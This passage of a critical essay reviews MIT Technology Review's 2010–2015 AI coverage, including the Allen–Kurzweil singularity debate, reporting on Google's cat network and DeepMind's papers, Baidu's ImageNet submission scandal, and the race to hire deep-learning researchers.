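# MIT Technology Review's AI coverage, 2010 to 2015

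## The magazine under Jason Pontin and its 2011 debate on the singularity

MIT Technology Review is an American magazine about new technologies, founded in 1899 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which still owns it. Between 2010 and 2015, under editor Jason Pontin, its reporters covered the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), and the rush by Google and Facebook to hire experts in it. They also covered the first wide public argument over whether very capable machines might endanger humanity. In an earlier argument, in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed over whether machines would overtake human intelligence by 2045.

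### Owner, readers and staff

Before joining Technology Review, Pontin edited Red Herring, a magazine about technology companies, and then founded a journal on the business of the life sciences. MIT News' *Pontin joins Technology Review as editor-in-chief* announced his appointment on 21 June 2004, and he started in July. A year later he also became publisher, as MIT News' *Pontin named publisher of Technology Review* reported, making him responsible for both the stories and the revenue. He held both posts until 2 June 2017, the date of MIT Technology Review's *Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau Takes on Role of CEO and Publisher* (2017). The magazine had its own board of directors, and Pontin described it as a not-for-profit company.

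The magazine's readership moved online during Pontin's tenure. Its paid circulation in the United States was 315,000 in 2004. In a Digiday interview around 2012, Pontin put the American print readership at about 165,000 and the monthly audience across the websites, newsletters and foreign editions at about 4 million. Advertising brought in about a third of revenue. He disliked the idea of depending on it entirely, because a publisher whose only customers are advertisers will press the editor to serve them.

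In October 2012 Pontin relaunched the magazine as a "digital-first" publication, with the website ahead of print, and formally changed its name from Technology Review to MIT Technology Review. He also made the whole site free, where previously the most important stories had been behind a paywall. He told Adweek that much technology journalism was inaccurate, badly written and "obscured by hype, where everything is the next big thing". In January 2016 the magazine described the readers it sought as "highly educated and affluent business leaders", along with innovators and early adopters.

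Several reporters shared the AI coverage. Tom Simonite, who had spent five years at the British weekly New Scientist, covered hardware and software from San Francisco; his 2013 MIT Technology Review biography gives his title as senior editor for IT. Will Knight had also come from New Scientist, in 2008. Science Friday, an American radio programme, listed him as news and analysis editor around the time Google bought eight robotics companies in half a year, and he later became the magazine's senior editor for AI. Robert Hof, a contributing editor, had run BusinessWeek's Silicon Valley bureau for nine years, according to his AdExchanger author page. Antonio Regalado, formerly a science reporter at the Wall Street Journal, joined in July 2011 and is now senior editor for biomedicine, according to his MIT Technology Review biography.

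Alongside these writers, the magazine ran a column under the collective byline "Emerging Technology from the arXiv". It covered new work on the arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them. The column could report a technical result within days, which meant that it often covered research no referee had checked.

### What Pontin thought technology was for

The fullest statement of Pontin's outlook is *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012), an essay he published in MIT Technology Review in the month of the relaunch. He began with the Apollo programme, which cost $24 billion and employed around 400,000 people, and asked why nothing comparable had followed. Investors around Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, argued that venture capitalists had stopped funding ambitious companies and were backing trivial ones. Pontin thought this explanation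 was parochial, and also hypocritical, since several of the same men had grown rich on trivial companies. The essay briefly mentions Elon Musk, whose warnings about AI the magazine covered two years later, as a member of Thiel's circle.

Pontin argued that big problems go unsolved for different reasons. Sometimes people choose not to solve them. NASA had an outline plan for reaching Mars, but few voters wanted to pay for it. Sometimes institutions fail, as he thought they had on clean energy. Other problems are political, such as famine, which the economist Amartya Sen's evidence showed to be a failure of politics rather than a shortage of food. Pontin gave cancer and dementia as examples of problems that nobody understands well enough to solve. He concluded that technology could solve a big problem only if the public cared, institutions helped, the problem really was technological, and people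 understood it.

Pontin's essay doesn't mention AI as either a tool or a danger. The challenges he listed were already hurting people: lack of electricity and clean water, a changing climate, and disease. His priorities seem to have been stable, because when Palmer (2016) asked him for the great challenge of the coming year, he named climate change. At the start of 2016, he did discuss AI, but as a force in business. "The implications for every industry are staggering," he said in an announcement from MIT Technology Review (2016). The announcement promoted a conference to executives, so it is weak evidence of his private views, but it fits the readership the magazine was selling to.

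### The terms

A *neural network* is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighting some connections more than others, and passes on a result. Training means showing the program examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, so that its output moves closer to the right one. The units are named after nerve cells, but Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* explains that such networks rest on general mathematical principles and do not precisely mimic real neurons.

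*Deep learning* is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. In a network that recognises photographs, early layers typically come to respond to edges and later ones to shapes or whole objects. The network learns these features from raw data, without a programmer specifying them. In April 2013, the magazine chose deep learning for its annual list of breakthrough technologies (Hines, 2013, *MIT Technology Review’s 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013*).

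The *singularity* is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and further change becomes unpredictable. The word comes from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word as the title of his 2014 book. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

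### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Kurzweil based his case for a singularity around 2045 on what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a passage in which he argues that people expect the future to change at the pace they have recently lived through, whereas "technological change is exponential". His best-known illustration was that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when the century began. That figure depends on the rate of progress continuing to double. If it doubles every decade, so that the first decade brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and so on, the century's total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

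Allen, who had founded a brain research institute in Seattle, replied to Kurzweil with his colleague Mark Greaves in the second week of October 2011. Their reply came just before the Singularity Summit in New York, which drew several hundred believers and curious outsiders. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

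They first argued that the law was only an observation about past rates of change, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They then argued that faster chips would run existing programs faster without making them any cleverer, so a singularity by 2045 also needed smarter programs. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), an outline of the argument by a project that studies AI forecasts, finds three ways in which the essay allows for such programs to arise. Scientists might come to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch.

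Allen and Greaves thought all three approaches would be slow. Understanding the brain would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, where big discoveries, such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, came irregularly and unpredictably. Copying a brain would require knowing how its parts work together, they argued, just as simulating a bird's flight takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. Building an AI from scratch would also be slow because AI research was not improving exponentially, and they saw no reason to expect it to start.

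The "complexity brake" tied these points together. They argued that in many sciences each advance uncovers more complexity, which calls for more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories and so makes the next advance harder than the last. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) picked out the passage in which they applied this to the brain, where understanding neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". If that is right, computing power could grow exponentially while the knowledge needed to use it grows slowly and unevenly.

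Kurzweil answered in the same magazine on 19 October with *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He began by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title Allen was mocking, and had cited only a 2001 essay. A blogger on the site Al Fin reprinted long passages from both sides in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

Kurzweil defended the law by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very accurately. In the same way, he argued, individual inventions are unpredictable, but the price and performance of computing follow a steady curve. He accepted that particular technologies reach their limits. Vacuum tubes could shrink only so far, but as they neared that limit, engineers put more effort into finding a successor, and the wider trend continued. This is a decent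 answer to the jibe that such laws work until they don't, at least for hardware, but it does little for software, where there was no agreed quantity to plot.

Kurzweil read Allen as claiming that every neural structure was unique. He called that impossible, because the brain's design has to fit in the genome, and he put the relevant part of the genome at tens of millions of bytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, which is at least a million for every byte of design. Kurzweil concluded that the design must repeat itself heavily, and he estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognising mechanisms. He conceded that experience adds a great deal of information to this design, but said a machine can learn from experience too.

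The genome argument sets an upper limit on how much design there is to discover, but it doesn't show how hard the discovery will be. A short set of instructions can produce a process that takes decades to understand, and biologists who had the whole human genome in 2011 could not derive the brain's design from it.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. Researchers would have to learn how the types of neuron and the larger modules worked, and could then borrow their methods. He and Allen thus agreed that human-level AI would come through studying the brain, but disagreed about how long that would take. A remark Kurzweil made almost in passing weakened Allen's case more than this argument did. Much of AI, he wrote, had already "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

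The Al Fin blogger found Allen more realistic than Kurzweil and accused Kurzweil of assuming that all hard problems would be solved because others had been solved before. AI Impacts was more critical of Allen. It argued that his claims about the pace of brain science and AI were qualitative, and that showing researchers would miss a particular date would require measuring both how fast they were progressing and how far they had to go.

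### Whether understanding had to come first

The claim most open to attack in Allen and Greaves's essay is its premise that without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". Pontin's fourth condition, a year later, is similar. Cannon (2011) rejected the premise immediately, replying on 13 October in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, and AI did not develop that way, but his general point was sound.

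Engineers instead trained neural networks. An engineer who trains a network has to understand the training procedure and supply data and computing power. She does not need a theory of how a person recognises a face or writes a paragraph, and when training ends she may not know how the network does it either. The magazine's Will Knight later wrote an article about this, "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", which Afflictor excerpted. Knight described an experimental car, built by the chip maker Nvidia, that followed no instructions from a programmer, and warned that people had never before built machines "that operate in ways their creators don't understand".

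By late 2026 such networks could do a great deal of skilled work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is close to tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

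That counts heavily against the premise. It counts even more against the third branch of the argument, since trained networks are built from scratch, an approach from which Allen and Greaves had expected no exponential progress. They could still be right about the date, since there has been no singularity, 2045 is still 19 years off, and METR's tasks are mostly software, but it would be for a different reason than the one they gave. Kurzweil's record is mixed too. He was right about the importance of computing power, and the 2013 entry on deep learning credited "massive amounts of computational power" for the new results, but he had expected neuroscience to supply far more of the method than it did.

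### A debate about dates

Neither side spent much time on what the machines would do once they existed. Allen and Greaves came closest in their opening paragraph, where they recalled that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had asked what role people would have in a world where machines were as far above people as people are above their cats and dogs. They then mentioned Kurzweil's hope of copying human minds into computers, remarked "It's heady stuff", and turned to when the singularity might happen.

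Readers at the time noticed that the argument was about timing. Ayesha and Parag Khanna wrote in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, "The debate today is not what happens after the Singularity, but when", though they also asked for more attention to the decades of transition before it. Timing does affect safety, because a danger a century away leaves more time to prepare than one twenty years away. But an argument that superintelligent machines will come late gives no reason to think they will be harmless. Whether they will be harmless is a more pressing question if they are coming soon, so Kurzweil, who believed they were, had the stronger reason to raise it.

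In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) praised the book but faulted it for covering the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail while neglecting those from AI. The New Atlantis (2009) wrote that at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Kurzweil mostly repeated the book and answered common misconceptions instead of his smartest critics. When Allen challenged his dates in 2011, Kurzweil defended them.

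## How the magazine reported deep-learning results, 2012 to 2015

### The cat network

In December 2011, two months after Allen and Kurzweil's exchange, researchers at Google and Stanford University released *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011). The paper described a neural network that had learned to respond to pictures of cats. Most image-recognition programs of the time learned from *labelled data*, examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as a photograph tagged "cat". Labelling takes a lot of work, so the researchers tested how much a network could learn from unlabelled data.

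Researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million stills, each from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network's task was to reproduce each picture at its output. The training formula penalised the use of many features at once, which favoured features that many pictures share.

The researchers then searched the trained network for single units that responded to particular things. This step did need labels. To find a unit for cats, they showed the network 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and picked the unit whose response best separated the two groups. It was right 74.8% of the time, while answering "not a cat" every time would have scored 64.8%. The best unit for human bodies scored 76.7%, and the best for human faces 81.7%. As a check, they removed every training picture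 in which another program could find a face, and the face score fell to 72.5%.

In a second experiment, the researchers took the network they had trained on unlabelled data and trained it further on ImageNet, a library of millions of labelled photographs. For comparison, they trained a copy on ImageNet's labels alone.

| Photographs sorted correctly | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
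| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labelled training only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, unlabelled training first | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The rise from 9.3% to 15.8% is the "70 percent" improvement that newspapers and magazines repeated. The network achieved about two-thirds of that gain without any training on unlabelled data. This training mattered more on the smaller set of categories, where the network beat the old record by 15% with it and fell just short without it.

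MIT Technology Review's *Self-Taught Software*, a short summary published on 21 August 2012, described the scale of the experiment correctly but misreported the results. According to the magazine, the system could recognise "3,200 items in all", a figure that does not appear in the paper. Someone probably multiplied 15.8% by 20,000, the rounded number of categories, which gives 3,160. But 15.8% is the share of photographs that the network sorted correctly, and those photographs could have come from every category.

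The magazine also wrote that the system was most effective at cats and human faces, although it did better on bodies than on cats. It added that the system "doesn't need labeled examples", which was true of the YouTube training but not of the ImageNet test, the source of the 70% figure. Dean and Ng (2012), two of the project's leaders, had already explained on Google's blog in June, in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, that they had used unlabelled images to augment "a much more limited set of labeled data".

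### What a 25% improvement in speech recognition meant

In October 2012 the magazine followed up with *Google Puts Its Virtual Brain Technology to Work*, about Google's use of neural networks for speech recognition on Android phones. Vincent Vanhoucke, who helped lead the work, told the magazine that the improvement was 20 to 25 percent "in terms of words that are wrong".

Google could have meant that the new system made 20 to 25% fewer errors, or that it identified 20 to 25% more words correctly, which would be a far larger gain. Suppose the old system got 200 words wrong in every 1,000, for an accuracy of 80%. Cutting errors by 20 to 25% would leave 150 to 160 and raise accuracy to 84 or 85%. Identifying 20% more words correctly would raise it to 96%.

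Google meant the relative reduction in the error rate. Vanhoucke wrote in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, an August 2012 post on Google's research blog, that the research "reduces the error rate by over 20%". The magazine quoted the right measure but didn't explain it or give the starting error rate, which readers needed to tell how good the system was. Reed, a writer for the technology site BGR, soon misreported the result as a 20 to 25 percent improvement in the software's ability to identify words correctly.

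The October article also made a smaller mistake, giving the length of the YouTube training as 10 days instead of the three reported in the paper. Google had added to the confusion, since Dean and Ng had written that they showed the network YouTube "for a week".

### Hof's feature and Markoff's

The magazine's fullest treatment of deep learning was *Deep Learning*, Robert Hof's feature for the April 2013 list of breakthrough technologies. The editors defined a breakthrough in *The 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2013* (2013) as "an advance that gives people powerful new ways to use technology". Hof opened with Kurzweil, who had joined Google in January as a director of engineering, drawn by the company's computing resources and progress in deep learning.

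Hof correctly reported the speech result, writing that the number of errors had fallen "by up to 25 percent". He was less careful with the cat network. He wrote that it had correctly categorised the YouTube images 16% of the time, but the score came from ImageNet's photographs. The YouTube stills had no labels, so nobody could have scored the network on them that way. He also called the system almost twice as good as any previous effort, which is a generous description of a 70% improvement, and he left out the 15% gain on the smaller set of categories.

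The New York Times reported much of this first. John Markoff's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (2012) covered the cat network on 25 June, two months before the magazine did. His broader article on the field, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, appeared on 23 November 2012, five months before Hof's. Markoff and Hof both described the cat network, a drug-discovery contest run by Merck, and a lecture in China at which Microsoft's software transcribed and translated its research chief, Richard Rashid, as he spoke. The magazine covered speech recognition before Markoff's November article did. Its piece was out by 9 October, when Speech Technology Group's *Google deploys 'virtual brain' for smarter searches* (2012) summarised it.

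Markoff reported the main number more accurately. He tied the 15.8% to a library of 14 million pictures, which was ImageNet, though he wrote 16,000 computers instead of 16,000 processor cores. The two reporters gave quite different figures for Microsoft's software. Hof wrote that it had a 7% error rate at the lecture. Markoff quoted Rashid's statement that it got one word in seven or eight wrong, which is 12.5 to 14%. Hof's figure may describe that one performance, but a reader would have taken it as the state of the art.

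Hof gave more space to doubts about the whole approach. He interviewed Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, who objected that brains learn from sequences, while Google had trained its network on still images. "Google's attitude is: lots of data makes up for everything," Hawkins told him. Markoff ended with an opposing forecast that has held up much better than Hawkins's criticism. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a pioneer of deep learning, said that neural networks would keep improving as long as researchers kept making them "bigger and faster".

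### DeepMind's papers and the review of 2014

The London company DeepMind used a different kind of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards, such as a game score, without anyone showing it the right moves. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) applied it to seven Atari 2600 games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The network received the last four frames of the screen and estimated the future score that would follow from each available joystick action.

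Training relied on a simple consistency rule. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings at once plus the value of the best action available afterwards, slightly discounted because it comes later:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), averaged over what might happen next.

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount, while s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. If moving left earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 10 points, and γ is 0.9, then moving left is worth 9 points. Whenever the network's estimate differed from the value given by the rule, the training procedure adjusted the network's connections to reduce the difference.

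Earlier researchers had found that neural networks trained this way could become unstable, partly because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and partly because the program's current behavior determines which frames come next. DeepMind's program therefore stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them.

The researchers used the same design and settings for all seven games. The program beat every earlier learning method on six of them and an expert human player on three. The result was real but limited, and the paper reports it that way. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the field, treats learning joystick movements directly from screen images as a major achievement, and notes that researchers succeeded across 57 Atari games in 2020, after a few had proved difficult.

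The system in DeepMind's second notable paper turned out to be less useful than it first seemed. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached a memory to a neural network, so that it could write information down and read it later. The name refers to Alan Turing's imaginary computer with an endless tape. Because every part of the system responds smoothly to small changes, the researchers could train the reading and writing along with the rest. They reported "preliminary results" in which it learned from examples of inputs and outputs to copy, sort and recall data. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) found that researchers had used it only on simple algorithmic tasks, and that its training was slow and unstable. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground* described a successor that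 DeepMind had built in the meantime, with more flexible access to its memory.

The magazine's review of the year in AI, published at the end of 2014, mentioned neither paper (MIT Technology Review, 2014). It mentioned DeepMind for the price Google had paid for it and for its founder's interest in the brain. Its examples of striking research were a Facebook program that could tell nearly as well as people whether two photographs showed the same person, and a Google program that described scenes in short sentences. A general reader could grasp both results at once. A program that learned to act from nothing but a score was harder to explain, but probably more important for a reader wondering where AI was heading.

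The review was otherwise careful. It called the units in these networks "crude simulated neurons", pointed out how much energy it took to train them, and opened by warning that software close to human intelligence "remains far off".

### Baidu and the ImageNet test

By 2015 ImageNet had become the standard contest for image recognition, and companies were competing over fractions of a percentage point. In May the Chinese search company Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, compared with Google's 4.82%, a difference of about 240 images in a test of 100,000. The magazine reported the record and the computer behind it in an article that Pharmaceutical Intelligence reposted as *Chinese Search Company Baidu Built a Giant Artificial Intelligence Supercomputer* (2015). Ren Wu, who led the Baidu team, told a conference audience that his company was "now leading the race in computer intelligence",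 a quote that the South China Morning Post's *Baidu supercomputer beats Google and Microsoft in image recognition test* credited to the magazine.

Contestants sent their answers to a server that hid the correct labels and returned only a score. The rules allowed two submissions a week, because a team that can test many slightly different programs can keep whichever happens to suit the hidden images. On 2 June the organisers reported on the contest's website that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November and mid-May, when the limit would have permitted about 48 (ImageNet, 2015). The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months, and Wu's team apologised for what it called a mistake. Wu later disputed the organisers' version of events, as the computer-vision blog Zbigatron reported.

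The magazine's response, *Why and How Baidu Cheated an Artificial Intelligence Test*, was better than its report of the record. Inverse's *Chinese Software Giant Baidu Cheats Its Way Past Google on AI Test* quoted the article's explanation that such tests were the "currency" in which research groups compared their progress. In a passage that a forum user copied into *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*, the magazine also reported that some experts thought the tiny margins had made the contest increasingly meaningless, which was useful context for readers who had seen the earlier boast.

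The magazine's wording went further than the evidence, though. The organisers wrote of a "violation of the regulations" and said Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams'. They didn't say how much of the 0.24-point lead came from the extra submissions, and nobody outside Baidu could have known. The magazine also called the affair machine learning's "first cheating scandal". The Conversation's *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) objected in its headline to presenting research this way. The objection is fair, but Baidu and its rivals were already treating the contest as a race.

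### Knight's profile of Gary Marcus

In December 2015, Will Knight profiled Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, in the feature *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* Marcus was a psychologist at New York University who had founded Geometric Intelligence. He had spent years studying how children learn verbs, and he took errors such as "goed" and "breaked", which children have probably never heard, as evidence that they work out rules and apply them to new cases. His two-year-old son, who knew "thirty-three" and "seventy-seven", had just asked whether 11 was "onety-one".

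Marcus argued that deep-learning systems lacked this ability and so needed many thousands of examples to learn anything. Knight once wrote that a system would have to see millions of images to recognise particular species of birds. That figure is about right for a whole training set but too high for a single species. The ImageNet collection that Google used in 2012 had some 14 million images in 22,000 categories, or around 640 per category.

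Knight was less critical of Marcus's company than its evidence warranted. Marcus wouldn't disclose what it was building, and he said its algorithms had beaten deep learning in several tests but hadn't published the results. Knight made the secrecy clear and admitted that he felt lost, yet he called the work "surely significant". He also guessed that Google or Facebook might buy the company. Uber bought it in 2016, according to Penguin Random House's *Gary Marcus*.

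Marcus ended the interview by asking to see an AI system that could reason about everyday rules and put the answer in a new sentence. His son had done this when he explained that Big Bunny would come to school because Bear and Platypus were eating. Today's chatbots do it routinely. They learned it mainly from enormous quantities of text, much as the researchers Marcus criticised were trying to do with transcripts of conversations. His complaint about efficiency has held up better, since chatbots are trained on vastly more language than any child hears.

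### The brain comparison

The magazine explained neural networks by comparing them with brains, from its first report to its last. *Self-Taught Software* described a system modelled on biological neurons. The October 2012 headline called it a "virtual brain". Hof wrote that deep learning "attempts to mimic the activity in layers of neurons in the neocortex", and compared training a network on labelled pictures with a child learning what a dog is.

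The comparison with the brain came largely from the researchers. Le and colleagues presented their experiment partly as a test of whether a baby could learn to group faces together without guidance, and Dean and Ng invited readers to think of the network as a small "newborn brain". But Le and colleagues also noted that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network, and Dean and Ng wrote that there was no accepted way to compare the two. The magazine often included similar caveats from scientists. In the October article, the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio likened Google's networks to the visual cortex but added that they were far smaller than a brain and couldn't reason about what they had learned.

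The comparison between neural networks and the brain now looks weak as a description of how the systems work. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* notes that a neural network has some of the flavour of a brain but little of its complexity. The comparison also encouraged the idea behind Allen's argument, that progress in AI would have to wait for progress in understanding the brain.

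One comparison between neural networks and the brain has aged well. In *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, a short 2015 interview by Tom Simonite, the Google researcher noted that people recognise an object in a fraction of a second, although their neurons are slow. He reasoned that the brain must do the job in a modest number of steps, each with many neurons working at once, and that a layered network can do the same. He thus gave a reason to expect that a fairly simple network could succeed, without claiming that it copies the brain.

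### The stress on unlabelled data

Simonite introduced that interview by writing that deep learning gets computers to recognise patterns "on their own". In the next sentence, he credited Sutskever with winning an image-recognition challenge in 2012. The winning network had learned from labelled photographs.

That network did more than the cat network to establish deep learning. It nearly halved the best previous error rate on the hardest image-recognition test of the day, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), and similar networks dominated the field afterwards. Yet neither Hof's feature nor Markoff's November article mentioned it. Both covered Google's cat experiment, which used a bigger computer. Hof described the need for labels as a drawback of 1980s neural networks, as though researchers had since overcome it. But Mnih and colleagues wrote at the end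 of 2013 that most successful applications of deep learning still required large amounts of hand-labelled data.

So a reader who relied on the magazine would have misunderstood why the technique was suddenly working. The magazine's mistakes about the cat network also made the software look more self-taught than it was. It reported the 16% score as a result on YouTube instead of ImageNet, and attached the 70% figure to a system that needed no labels.

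The magazine's coverage looks better in the longer term. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. In training, the model predicts a hidden word, and the text itself provides the correct answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, had advocated it for years. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he recalled that he had not expected its success to come mainly in language.

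## How it reported the hiring of AI researchers, 2013 to 2015

### Facebook's eight-person team

In 2013 few people knew how to make deep learning work, and the large internet companies were competing to hire them. On 20 September the magazine reported that Facebook had formed a group of eight, known internally as the AI team. Tom Simonite's article, which Salon also ran as *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts*, was mostly about the news feed, the personalised list of updates from a user's friends. Simonite wrote that an average user could see 1,500 updates, which Facebook's existing software cut to the 30 to 60 it ranked as most important. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, wanted to use deep learning to improve that selection.

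Facebook had given a different number six weeks earlier. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reported that the software picked about 300 of the 1,500 updates, and Blackman (2013), in *How does Facebook decide what to show you?*, quoted the same figure from the company's post. That is about 20%, whereas Simonite reported 2 to 4%. Both figures could be right if people read only some of what Facebook selects, but Simonite didn't explain the difference, which affects how much a reader would think the software was hiding.

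Simonite mentioned advertising once, in the second paragraph, writing that deep learning could "perhaps boost the company's ad targeting". He then listed what it might do with text and photographs, including working out emotions a writer hadn't stated and predicting people's future behaviour. About 700 million people were sharing details of their lives on Facebook every day, but he quoted nobody on privacy. The one outsider he interviewed, Elliot Turner, ran a company that rented out deep-learning software.

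He also didn't ask how Facebook decided that an update was important. The company had partly answered this in its August post, which reported that people read fewer updates and left fewer likes and comments when Facebook stopped ranking the feed and showed updates chronologically. Facebook was therefore judging its software at least partly by how much it kept people reading and responding, which isn't the same as what they would choose on reflection. *Facebook looking for meaning in user posts with 'deep learning' algorithms* (2013), on the science site Phys.org, was blunter about the motive. It predicted that everyone concerned would call the project a success if it coaxed users into clicking on more ads.

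### Zuckerberg at Lake Tahoe

In December 2013 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went to NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at Lake Tahoe and announced that Yann LeCun of New York University would run a new Facebook laboratory. In a blog post, *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013), Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, and a co-author complained about the guards at the door and the rumours of secret acquisitions. They also reported that audience members had politely asked Zuckerberg about the dangers of holding so much data about so many people, and that he had dodged the question.

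One of the conference's two chairs responded six days later in *The Role of Corporate Involvement at NIPS* (2013). He found the visit exciting and thought that students benefited from well-paid jobs, but he worried that other scientists might be unable to check results that depended on a company's private data. He wrote that funding panels had begun asking why they should pay for research that Google could do with far greater resources. He also wondered whether companies should be luring the best students away "to improve ad-placement" when those students might have helped to cure diseases.

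### "Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?"

Antonio Regalado covered the hiring race in *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, published on 29 January 2014 under the heading "Business Impact". He began by asking what a dozen deep-learning researchers were worth and answered, "Apparently, more than $400 million". Google had reportedly paid that much that week for DeepMind, which had not yet released a product.

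The price Google paid for DeepMind was uncertain. The machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun reported a rumour of nearly $500 million in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?* In December, the magazine's profile of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), gave £400 million, or $650 million at the time. *DeepMind and Google*, a later report in the magazine *1843*, gave $600 million. Regalado's figure was therefore probably too low, possibly because someone had mistaken pounds for dollars. It works out at about $33 million per expert, and the December figure at about $54 million.

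The figure of a dozen came from Yoshua Bengio, who estimated that there were only about 50 deep-learning experts in the world, many of them still graduate students. If so, Google had hired nearly a quarter of them at once, and it already employed Geoffrey Hinton and several of his students. Braun thought that people with this level of skill probably numbered in the low hundreds. A British researcher estimated in *AI Developments* that the United Kingdom alone had tens of true experts, which is hard to reconcile with 50 worldwide. All three were guessing, with no agreed definition of an expert.

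Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told Regalado that the company employed "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent" of the leading experts in machine learning. The article never answers the question in its headline, because the top of Norvig's range is ten times the bottom, his estimate covered all of machine learning while Bengio was talking about deep learning, and he gave it before Google bought DeepMind.

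It explains much better why researchers were leaving universities. Norvig recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's", and boasted that any Google researcher who wanted a copy of the web could have one. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had compared the researchers' salaries to those of professional quarterbacks. Bengio had stayed in Montreal, where he could choose his own problems, and planned to go from four graduate students to 15.

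Regalado mentioned "the dismay of some academics" but quoted only one, Rubinsteyn, who objected that Silicon Valley gave people status for being rich. Regalado cited the Lake Tahoe blog post but left out its passage about Facebook's data. He also didn't mention the conference chair's worry about checking results, although Norvig's private copy of the web was a good example of the problem.

### Bengio's answer about power

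In his last paragraphs Regalado reasoned that companies wouldn't spend so heavily unless they expected AI to give them "a powerful edge". He wrote that perhaps it was time to wonder what the first company with a true AI would do with the power. He seemed a little embarrassed by the thought, which he introduced with "It may sound like a movie plot". He then wrote "Bengio says not to worry about that", and ended the article with Bengio explaining that companies wanted to apply machine learning to particular tasks. Their efforts were "on the way towards AI, but still far from it".

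Regalado had asked what a company would do with a true AI, and Bengio answered that no company would have one soon. Allen and Kurzweil had also argued about timing in the magazine two years earlier. "Not to worry" is Regalado's paraphrase, and it is stronger than anything he quoted from Bengio. A person can think a technology is distant and still think somebody should decide in advance who will control it.

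Bengio's view of the state of the research was common among experts. Braun likewise didn't think that machine learning was anywhere near real AI, and he considered DeepMind's Atari program close to what others had already published. Bengio's description of the companies' aims fitted Google's work on speech recognition, but two of the organisations in the article were trying to build the thing Regalado was asking about. DeepMind wanted to build software that could learn to handle almost any problem, and according to Fortune (2020), LeCun set up Facebook's laboratory with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence.

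### What was already public about DeepMind

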